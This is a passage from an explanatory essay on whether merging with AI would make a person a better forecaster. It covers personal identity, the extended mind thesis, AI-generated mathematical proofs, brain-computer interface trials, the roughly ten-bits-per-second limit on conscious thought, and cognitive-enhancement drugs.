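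If psychological continuity is enough for survival, Dave becomes the forecaster as long as he grows gradually. But by the same theory, he could become a forecaster who did not remember him or share any of his aims. On the pattern view, whether Dave survives depends on how much his pattern may change. Under a strict version, he would cease to exist at the first worthwhile upgrade, while a loose version is hard to distinguish from psychological continuity.

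Parfit would treat survival as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The merged Dave is most closely connected to the original just after the merger, when his forecasts are only a little better than anyone else's. If great foresight takes a lot of growth or subjective time, it comes mostly to a being with little connection to the original Dave. The original Dave would have some reason to care about that being's success, but perhaps not much more than a parent has to care about a descendant's.

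Olson holds that survival depends on the body, so a living human with a cloud connection is still one of us, but an emulation that runs after the body has died is not, however well it remembers being human. Philosophers who base identity on the brain may also need to consider the body, since *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists as an open question whether an emulation must reproduce the original's body to keep the same person. On the view that identity is a further fact, a merged being could know everything about its own hardware and history and still not know whether it was Dave, and greater intelligence would not obviously answer that question.

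*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Philosophy*, uses these disagreements to pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to merge. It makes sense to want to become posthuman for your own sake only if your survival is a further fact that matters in itself. But the belief that you could get there by uploading or replacing your neurons makes sense only if you are no more than a pattern, and in that case, as Parfit argued, survival doesn't matter in the way you supposed. You might avoid the dilemma by wanting the foresight to exist for the sake of your children or projects, but then you needn't be the one who has it.

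Moravec accepted something close to this. He thought competition would keep reshaping minds in ways they hadn't chosen until nothing of the ancestral individual remained, so he concluded that in the long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on human heritage alone or together with uploaded people. If he is right, merger might affect who does the forecasting for a while after the singularity, but not in the long run.

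## Whether the person or the machine would do the understanding

Someone who keeps a living brain and connects it to a computer avoids most of the puzzles about copying, and may well survive the merger. But they wouldn't necessarily become a better forecaster, because the computer might do all the forecasting and send the result to their brain, just as it could have sent it to a screen.

Hutter thought that linking a human brain directly to a computer couldn't cause an intelligence explosion in the brain itself, because the brain's capacity is limited. The brain and computer together might undergo one, but only because the artificial part keeps growing, eventually making the brain superfluous. He concluded that interfaces can amplify intelligence only for a while, until either the arrangement breaks down or the person effectively becomes virtual, which he described as "a gradual way of getting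 sucked into the inside world". He also doubted that drugs or genetic engineering could bring about a singularity.

Like Hutter, Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part to eventually do most of the thinking, but he sees this as the person growing rather than the brain becoming useless.

### How fast the brain's share shrinks

If the machine part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year while the brain stays the same, then after *n* years the machine has 2^*n* times the brain's capacity, and the brain supplies 1/(2^*n* + 1) of the total. The brain's share is a half at the start, 1/1025 after ten years, and less than a millionth after twenty.

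Yudkowsky once made a similar calculation for the whole planet, in which humans become "a vanishing quantity in the equation" ten years after computers match them. Sullivan thought that comparing total computing with total human thought was misleading, because most of a brain's work is overhead, such as seeing, hearing and dealing with office politics. Allowing for this overhead makes the brain's share of the merged system even smaller. If only a hundredth of the brain is free to work on forecasts, but all of the machine is, the brain's share after ten years is about one part in 100,000.

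These shares measure computing capacity, which is a poor guide to how much the brain matters. Suppose a forecast takes 99 hours of work by the machine and one hour by the brain, and all the machine's growth goes into speed. After ten doublings, the machine finishes its part in about six minutes while the brain still needs an hour. The brain then has 1/1025 of the capacity but takes up 91 percent of the time. If the brain contributes something the machine can't, it may be the most valuable part of the system. If it doesn't, people who need forecasts quickly will leave it out.

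A better test is to remove the brain and see whether the forecasts get worse. Hutter's claim that the brain becomes superfluous implies that they won't. The dilution makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the brain might know something the machine doesn't. For example, people often have private intentions that could improve a forecast, although they could also type these into an ordinary computer.

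### Notebooks, implants and the edge of a mind

A defender of merger could reply that this draws the line between person and machine in the wrong place. If the machine is part of the person's mind, the person is doing the forecasting, whichever part does most of the processing.

The best-known argument for counting more of a machine's work as the person's own thinking is in *The Extended Mind*, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). In one of their examples, players of the computer game Tetris turn falling blocks to fit them into gaps. Imagining a block turning takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether a block will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant can turn the block as quickly as the button does. They count the implant's work as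 part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since it does the same job.

Their other example is about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make his case so clear:

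1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers don't require a fast connection for something outside the brain to count as part of the mind. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose own memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and they think she clearly still has beliefs. If they are right, Vinge was wrong to use bandwidth to decide where the self ends, and a low data rate wouldn't by itself stop an implant from becoming part of someone.

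A reliable forecasting computer could have the first three features, whether it was implanted or carried in a pocket. The fourth is harder to meet, because Otto's notebook holds things he has already learned, while a forecasting machine is useful for reaching conclusions its owner hasn't. If the fourth feature is necessary, a new forecast becomes the owner's belief only when the owner hears it and accepts it. If it isn't, anything stored in the machine could count as the owner's belief before the owner has heard it, including anything the manufacturer put there. Clark and Chalmers considered the fourth feature arguable. They also asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and left the question open.

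The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the thesis, separates its claim about processing from its claim about beliefs. Forecasting is mostly processing, so a defender of merger can give up the claim about beliefs and still say that the machine's work is part of the person's thinking, as with the Tetris implant.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to that claim too. They argue that something can be coupled to a mind, with each constantly affecting the other, without being part of that mind. In their contribution to Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they joked about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls the alternative embedded cognition, in which the environment can support thinking without being part of the thinker.

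Adams and Aizawa also argued that the brain's states have meaning of their own, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people interpret them. This is a good objection to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. It is weaker against a modern AI, whose internal states can track the world whether or not anybody reads them. But an AI that has meaningful states of its own starts to look like a separate mind, and joining with it would be more like forming a partnership than growing a new part of the brain.

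Clark and Chalmers accept that a spouse can play the notebook's role. In a footnote they mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife, Nell, who rarely forgot one. She recognized people for him in the crowded lobbies at college championships. His memory may have extended to her, but that would not make him good at names. Nyholm (2023) makes a distinction that fits this case, between AI that extends people's minds and AI that enables them to behave in "artificially intelligent ways". Someone who repeats an AI's forecasts might only be behaving in such ways, without their mind being extended.

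Proponents of the extended mind thesis also have to say whose mind is being extended. Clark has written that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this to challenge it, and considers systems in which a machine is at the center and humans extend its thinking. A brain with 1/1025 of a system's capacity could hardly be the system's most active element. By the reasoning Clark and Chalmers applied to Otto and his notebook, the person might then be an extension of the machine's mind.

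In *Rise of the humanbot*, Solé (2017) argued that a machine needn't be intelligent to blur the boundary between itself and a person. He imagined someone with a failing memory living for a long time with a robot that can talk and learn. As their shared memories become tangled, the two might cease to be separate individuals, depending partly on the mental abilities of each. A healthy person paired with a superintelligence would also be the mentally weaker partner.

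Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognizing this should change how they think about AI's threats and promises. Clark also recommended extended cognitive hygiene. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene* quotes his advice that people become "better estimators of what to trust and when". This is sensible, but it conflicts with the third feature of Otto's notebook, because the more carefully you check an AI's answers, the less it resembles a memory that you accept without checking. Practice might make some of the checking automatic, since people already trust some memories more than others.

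Generative AI can also supply part of what a person sets out to do. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work that falls between what people direct themselves and what outside tools contribute. Clark and Chalmers quote a novel in which a man called Zhang finds that answers come to him even after he has disconnected from a computer system. "How do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" he asks. If a merger worked as smoothly as Kurzweil hopes, a merged forecaster might also be unable to tell their own thinking from the machine's.

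### A superhuman mind with a human-sized top

In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Vinge described a kind of superhuman that could still include a person. He suggested that its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human. Humans already do most of their mental work unconsciously, including much of what they call creativity, and a superhuman might be much like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". He drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's view of the mind as a society of simpler agents. The top agent would make decisions using what the others sent it. It might not be very impressive itself, but the whole organization would be more creative and competent than any human.

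This is the best case for merger, because a human brain would have about the right capacity for the top-level job. Sullivan thought companies already work this way. He wrote that a human chief executive makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing", with consequences that are superhuman in both complexity and scale.

A merged person of this kind might experience forecasts as hunches. Asked whether a treaty will last until 2060, she would feel that it probably won't, and such feelings would usually be right. They would come mostly from the machine, whereas a chess grandmaster who sees a strong move at a glance relies on his own brain. So although it would be natural to say that she is forecasting, her claim to the skill seems weaker than the grandmaster's. The machine might also be able to replace her, as a company replaces a chief executive who leaves, or do without her.

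The comparison with companies also shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. Sullivan pointed out that a company can blunder because its chief executive is stupid, or because a clever one gets bad data, and he didn't think direct neural links would guarantee good sense. A chief executive can at least question the staff or hire an outside auditor, whereas a merged person who doubted a hunch would probably get reassurance from the same machinery that produced it.

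Merging with a computer may disappoint anyone who hopes to become superhuman, because the conscious person in charge might understand no more than before.

### A proof that arrived before the understanding

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with many results that no human worked out. One is the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the most edges you ever need to walk along to get from one corner to another. A cube has six sides, three dimensions and a diameter of three. Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, as it is for the cube. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample that exceeded this limit by about 5 percent. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial version, which says that some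 polynomial in these two numbers always limits the diameter.

In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried and failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that the conjecture is false. Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the same release also settled the problem he had chosen for another such collaboration.

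In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the conjecture without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts could still explain what followed from it. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof means that no version restricted to exact corners can always finish in polynomial time. But practical software uses tricks such as slightly perturbing the numbers in the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a perturbed method does run in polynomial time. Together, the two results prove that perturbation helps. An AI told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so the disproof has limited practical relevance.

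Huiberts therefore made good use of the answer before learning why it was true. Doing so took expert knowledge of the simplex method, so someone who knew only that the conjecture was false couldn't have done it.

Learning why a result is true takes more work. Kalai wrote that his colleague Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study the new results. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had described the manuscripts in another release as "a form of raw research data", and the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners described how mathematicians normally come to understand a proof. They discuss and simplify it until, ideally, a student can learn it from a textbook. The signatories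 called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm mathematics.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász was more welcoming in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He argued that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics but shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. In both positions, people still have to acquire understanding after the machine has finished, which may take a long time. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) reported that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line Lean archive. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months, and the reader might still not know why the hypothesis is true.

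### What the person would have to share

Huiberts could trust an unread proof because Lean had checked it. Nothing like Lean can check a forecast before the date it concerns. People can look at the forecaster's record, but a record from before an intelligence explosion may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The alternative is to judge the reasons for the forecast. Anyone who can't do that has to take the forecast on trust, whether it comes through an implant or from a screen.

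Merger would extend a person's own prediction horizon only if the person shared in the reasoning behind the forecast. Even an unenhanced person could receive the conclusions by using the same machine. The merged person's brain would have to make the forecast better than the machine could make it alone. The person would also need to know what the forecast depends on and how it would change if, say, a government fell or an assumption proved false.

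Chess offers a small example of what happens without that kind of understanding. In a comment on *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a reader described chess players who memorize long sequences of computer moves and flounder once the game leaves their preparation. Ashe Vazquez Nunez, who wrote the essay, counts personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but sees a meaningful difference between these and a Go-playing AI.

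To understand a forecast, a merged person might need only a good summary and the ability to question it, but a patient unenhanced person could probably use the same summary. Improving the forecast is harder, and Hutter's argument suggests that a brain of fixed size could do it only for a limited time. In the early years of a merger, when the machine part was only a few times more capable than the brain, the two might forecast better together than either could alone. Later, the person would have to move into the machine part to keep contributing, which would bring back all the doubts about uploading.

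A person whose mind stayed in the brain could still choose the questions. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urged mathematicians to take a similar role by deciding what they want to happen in mathematics instead of asking what will happen to it. That role could be satisfying and powerful, but an unenhanced person with a keyboard could fill it too.

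## Clinical trials of brain-computer interfaces

Clinical trials can show whether an implant does anything for its user that a keyboard couldn't. Almost all the volunteers so far had lost the ability to type or speak clearly because of paralysis, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many of them gain a great deal from an implant, but it restores abilities they had before, while merger would have to add new ones.

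### From electrodes to words

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can pick them up. The fullest account of a working system comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. They followed a man with ALS, known as T15, who enrolled in 2023 at the age of 45 and used his implant at home for nearly two years. It works like this:

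1. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the area of T15's brain that controls the muscles of speech. Wires lead out through his scalp to computers on a cart.
2. Each electrode samples the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. Software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and also measures the signal's power at the frequencies typical of spikes.
3. These two measures from 256 electrodes make 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. A neural network called the decoder converts them into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, which it updates every 80 milliseconds.
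4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesizer can read out the finished sentence in a voice modeled on the one T15 had before his illness.

The researchers trained the decoder on sentences they had asked T15 to say and on others he confirmed it had decoded correctly. The decoder keeps adjusting during use because the signals drift from day to day.

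The system takes in nearly 8 million voltage samples per second and puts out about one word per second. It needs detailed recordings despite this low output. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares this to a speed camera, which has to take a sharp picture to read a license plate even though the plate number is only a few characters long.

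The decoder detects T15's attempts to move his mouth and tongue. It has no access to his reasons for saying something. The language models supply some of the wording, so errors can come out as fluent English. One sentence that T15 rated "mostly correct" was about someone "creating a video game for killer whales".

### The speech trials

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reported the first implant to decode speech from a large vocabulary. The volunteer, who had ALS, produced text 3.4 times as fast as the previous record. In the same year, Sean Metzger and colleagues placed a sheet of electrodes on the surface of a woman's brain after a stroke had taken her speech, and used the signals to produce text, a voice and the facial movements of an avatar. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) compares these trials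 with the first results from participant T15, described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024). The word error rate in the table below is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

| Trial | Volunteers | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% (9.1% with 50 words) |
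| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | about 1,000 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 (T15) | 125,000 | about 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking aloud | 1 (T15) | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | 1 (T15) | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2023, but speed has not. People talk at about 160 words per minute, and every volunteer was still at less than half that rate.

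The 2026 trial's two best-known figures come from different conditions. T15 averaged 56 words per minute in everyday use, but the word accuracy above 99 percent comes from sessions in which he repeated sentences from a screen. In everyday use, he marked 53 percent of his 183,060 sentences as exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 13 percent, and called 26 percent mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If every sentence had that length and errors were independent, getting 53 percent of sentences exactly right would mean getting about 94 percent of words right. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster and T15 used several versions of the decoder.

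The practical benefit is clear. Without the implant, T15 could communicate at about 6 words per minute using a head-controlled mouse, or hardly faster through an expert interpreter. With the implant he spent more than 3,800 hours talking to family and friends, writing emails and doing a full-time job.

Later work tried to make communication through implants more like natural speech. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a "brain-to-voice" system that turns neural signals into sound within 10 milliseconds. The user hears the voice while trying to speak and can control its pace and intonation. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues, who reported the system in 2025, found that listeners could understand nearly 60 percent of the words, so the system gained expressiveness but lost considerable clarity.

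Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked whether users need to attempt speech at all. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, they recorded brain activity from four people while they imagined speaking. In real-time decoding with a 50-word vocabulary, three of them had error rates of 14, 24 and 33 percent. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, two of them had error rates between 26 and 54 percent.

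This is the closest any trial has come to what people usually mean by reading thoughts, though the results are less dramatic than that phrase suggests. In one task, volunteers counted colored shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, and the decoder still picked out numbers that tended to rise as they counted. When the researchers asked them to think about something such as a favorite movie quote, the output was mostly gibberish. Inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech, with the same words producing similar patterns in both. The researchers could therefore train a decoder to ignore inner speech, or keep the system locked until the user thought of a password.

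Participant T15 took part in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 trials, and Willett's volunteer was also one of Kunz's four participants. Much of what is known about speech implants therefore comes from a few people.

### Measuring a cursor in bits

Many implants move a cursor instead, and researchers usually report their speed in bits per second. The volunteer selects targets from a grid, and the bit rate is

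*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*)/*t*

where *N* is the number of targets, *C* and *E* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard on which one key has to be "delete", which is why it uses *N* − 1. It subtracts errors because each one takes a further correct selection to undo.

Suppose a volunteer choosing among 36 targets makes 12 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in ten seconds. That is one net correct selection per second. Each net correct selection counts as log₂(35), or about 5.1 bits, so the rate is about 5.1 bits per second.

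With the implant, T15 achieved 1.67 bits per second on a grid of 36 targets, or about one net selection every three seconds, and 2.90 on a grid of 196 smaller targets. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, gave him 2.59 on the large targets but only 0.80 on the small ones. The implant was worse than eye tracking on the large targets and much better on the small ones, so a quoted bit rate should specify the grid.

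For comparison, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 5 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit per second for Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery. These figures come from a different formula, based on target size and distance, so they allow only a rough comparison between T15 and a healthy mouse user.

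### The companies and their figures

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes a wireless implant with more than a thousand electrodes on threads inserted into the brain. In a 2024 progress report, the company wrote that its first volunteer, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits per second in his first session and later reached 8.0, while its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Some of the threads had meanwhile pulled out of his brain, which slowed him until Neuralink changed its software. These are the fastest cursor figures cited here, but Neuralink designed the game, ran the sessions and chose what to publish. The company is now also testing speech. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, described a volunteer whose imagined speech was played aloud in the voice they had before their illness, but peer-reviewed data are still to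 come.

Synchron avoids open brain surgery by passing a stent with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In results published in 2021, its first two users typed about 14 and 20 correct characters per minute, using an eye tracker to aim and the implant to click. In 2024 Synchron announced that none of the six patients in its American trial had died or suffered lasting disability because of the device within a year. That is good evidence of safety in a small group, but not of a fast connection. A slower connection is an understandable trade-off, because electrodes in a blood vessel are further from the neurons.

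Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first volunteer with its fully implanted device, a woman in her 60s, had used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement quotes sentences that came out exactly as she intended, including "Okay, I have a lot to say." They are encouraging, but a company naturally picks its best examples. Academic and commercial trials also share researchers. David Brandman, a senior author of the 2026 trial with T15, is the lead principal investigator of Paradromics' study.

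In the same month, Stoddard's *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (2026) reported on a study of a device that may let paralyzed people talk and gesture at the same time.

Two of these companies say they want to do more than treat disease. Paradromics says its platform is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and Musk has described Neuralink as a high-bandwidth link "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". Merge Labs has gone further, making a close union with AI its goal from the start. Sam Altman co-founded the company, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and OpenAI as a major investor. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry signals by ultrasound without putting implants into brain tissue. At launch it had a research program but no human trial. All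 three companies have to raise money from people who find enhancement exciting, so their goals show what they hope to sell and aren't evidence that it will work.

### Writing to the brain

All the systems described so far read from the brain. According to the 2026 review, speech implants are one-directional because they send no stimulation back to the user. T15 learns what his computer is doing by looking at it and listening to it, as people without implants do.

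Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it because a decoder needs only a reliable statistical link between spikes and intentions. A computer can learn that link from examples in a day or two, even if nobody understands the neural code, and it can ignore most of the brain's neurons. To write, engineers have to produce activity that the brain will treat as meaningful. Current from an electrode excites nearby cells and fibers regardless of their function, and it can't easily reproduce the separate timing of thousands of neurons. Engineers also find it hard to tell whether a signal has got through without asking the user. Language models can correct errors in a decoder's output, but the brain has to interpret a garbled signal without such help.

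The brain can sometimes learn to use a crude signal very well. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through at most a couple of dozen electrodes, and many of them learn to follow speech. It helps that nerve fibers for different pitches lie in order along the inner ear, so engineers know roughly where to send each sound, but nobody has found a similar layout for arguments or forecasts.

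Brain implants have also provided a sense of touch on a small scale. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites a 2021 trial by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, in which a paralyzed man controlled a robotic arm with an implant. When the researchers also stimulated his brain to give him a sense of touch, his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

Visual implants have a poor history. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful", because every patient was still legally blind after decades of work, and some had been left with unsupported hardware in their eyes when companies closed. That verdict needs revising after the trial of PRIMA that Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025. PRIMA is a 378-pixel chip that sits under the retina and receives images from a camera in a pair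 of glasses. Of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration examined after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The glasses can also magnify, which helped. Science Corporation, which owns PRIMA, has an interest in the result, but reading an eye chart is a fairly objective test.

PRIMA stimulates cells in the eye, and the rest of the visual system works as usual. Stimulating the brain directly has achieved less. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could see points of light and recognize some letters.

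The trials most relevant to enhancement try to improve memory. They generally recruit people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and worked out which firing patterns went with remembering an image correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. Patients did about 37 percent better than their own baseline on a short-term test and 35 percent better on one with a longer delay.

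Also in 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used a program that stimulated patients' brains only when their brain activity predicted that they were about to fail to store a word. The 25 patients recalled about 15 percent more words. In 2016, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighboring area without this kind of feedback made memory worse, so timing and place seem to matter a great deal.

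These trials show that a brain implant can improve a mental ability. But epilepsy often damages memory, so a patient who does better than their own baseline may only be closer to normal. Remembering more words from a list is also very different from reasoning better.

No trial has raised a healthy person's reasoning above normal. This is weak evidence that implants can't do so, because hardly anyone has been able to try. Brain surgery carries risks of bleeding and infection that are hard to justify for someone who can already speak and type. So nobody has yet run the most direct test, which would check whether healthy volunteers reason better using an AI through an implant than using the same AI on a screen.

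### Ten bits per second

A supporter of merger could reply that today's connections are too slow. Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because they can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister think he is wrong about where the problem lies. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second.

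A fast typist working at 120 words per minute, with five characters per word, strikes ten keys per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count because they don't change the text.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Competitors typically spend about as long looking as moving, which would be odd if their hands were the bottleneck. The senses, by contrast, collect roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of a brain implant, since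 they predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits per second.

The estimate of 10 bits per second depends on what counts as information. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later developed this criticism in a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and forecasting is mostly a conscious task.

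The estimated rate is imprecise even for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. It gives 13 for listening to English and 39 for speaking, largely because the two estimates make different assumptions about how predictable speech is. The argument would change little if the true figure were 40, because a megabit-per-second link would still be 25,000 times faster.

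A more serious gap is that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang notes that they can't exclude a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, and that the size of any such stream is unknown. Kunz's finding that inner speech resembles attempted speech is slight evidence against a hidden stream, but her team's electrodes were in motor cortex, which isn't the first place to look for abstract thought. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to bypass. He added that nobody knows why the limit exists.

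Jiang thinks the first gains from a better interface can be large, because it bypasses a damaged body and reduces errors, but that later gains shrink. An implant with more electrodes may detect several words a user is considering, but the user still has to choose one. Learning would have a similar limit, at least for physical skills. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else wouldn't work unless it happened to suit that person's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, which is what a forecaster would want most.

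Vinge was right in 1993 that a slow link would help stroke patients, but it could be even slower than the 100 bits per second he suggested. T15 communicated at 56 words per minute, which is less than 5 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's measure, and that was enough for him to keep a full-time job.

Vinge's link would carry a million bits per second through the optic nerve, a modest engineering target given that Zheng and Meister put the nerve's own capacity at up to 100 million. They also estimate that someone who learned at 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 30 billion bits. Vinge's link could deliver that much in under nine hours, but no trial has suggested a way for the brain to absorb it that quickly.

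Output speed limits forecasting even less. A probability to the nearest percentage point is one of 101 numbers, so it takes less than 7 bits to state, and a person can say it in about a second. Bits per second also don't measure the quality of a thought. A chess grandmaster's move carries no more information than a beginner's move chosen from the same list of legal moves. A much faster connection might therefore not improve what a person has to say, and a qualitatively better mind than a human's might still talk at 10 bits per second.

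Angle, the founder and chief executive of Paradromics, largely agrees. He argues that high-data-rate implants are still worth building because people who have lost their sight or movement want to see and move again, and a spoken description of a grandchild's face is a poor substitute for seeing it. But he accepts that Zheng and Meister's figures undermine the idea that people are limited by their input and output, and writes that "the best candidate for replacement may be—our thinking". This concession is more telling than it would be from a critic because his company sells faster connections.

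*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that the number of decisions that are really the user's own has a fixed limit, however powerful the connected machine becomes. Kitamura assumes that a decision is the user's own only if the crucial steps happen in the brain, and that the brain can't exchange information with a machine faster than it can process it. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and the model uses no experimental data. To raise the limit, Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain itself by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, at some risk to the user's identity.

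## Studies of drugs, genes and brain emulation

Adding organoids would change the brain itself instead of giving it a faster connection. Drugs are a much older way of trying to change the brain, and the evidence on them is more direct than the evidence on implants. Because taking a pill requires no surgery, many trials have tested drugs in healthy volunteers rather than in patients trying to regain a lost ability.

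### Drugs and brain stimulation

Most of these trials compare a single dose with a placebo. Meta-analyses pool many trials and usually report a standardized effect, which is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.2 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile.

In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved cognition by 0.12 standard deviations overall, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). If the overall effects carried over to IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, modafinil would raise it by about 2 points and methylphenidate by about 3 until the drug wore off.

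*Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older meta-analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues in which methylphenidate had an effect of 1.4 on memory. The later estimate for recall, 0.43, is less than a third as large. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the older meta-analysis found no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). Modafinil helps people who have missed sleep more than it helps rested people, as *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* notes, so part of its benefit is also a kind of restoration.

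Most laboratory tests of attention and recall are short and simple. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a harder task. Volunteers chose from items of different weights and values, trying to pack as much value as possible into a knapsack of limited capacity. Packing the items with the best ratio of value to weight often fails, so people have to search systematically. Forty people aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate visits, in an order they didn't know.

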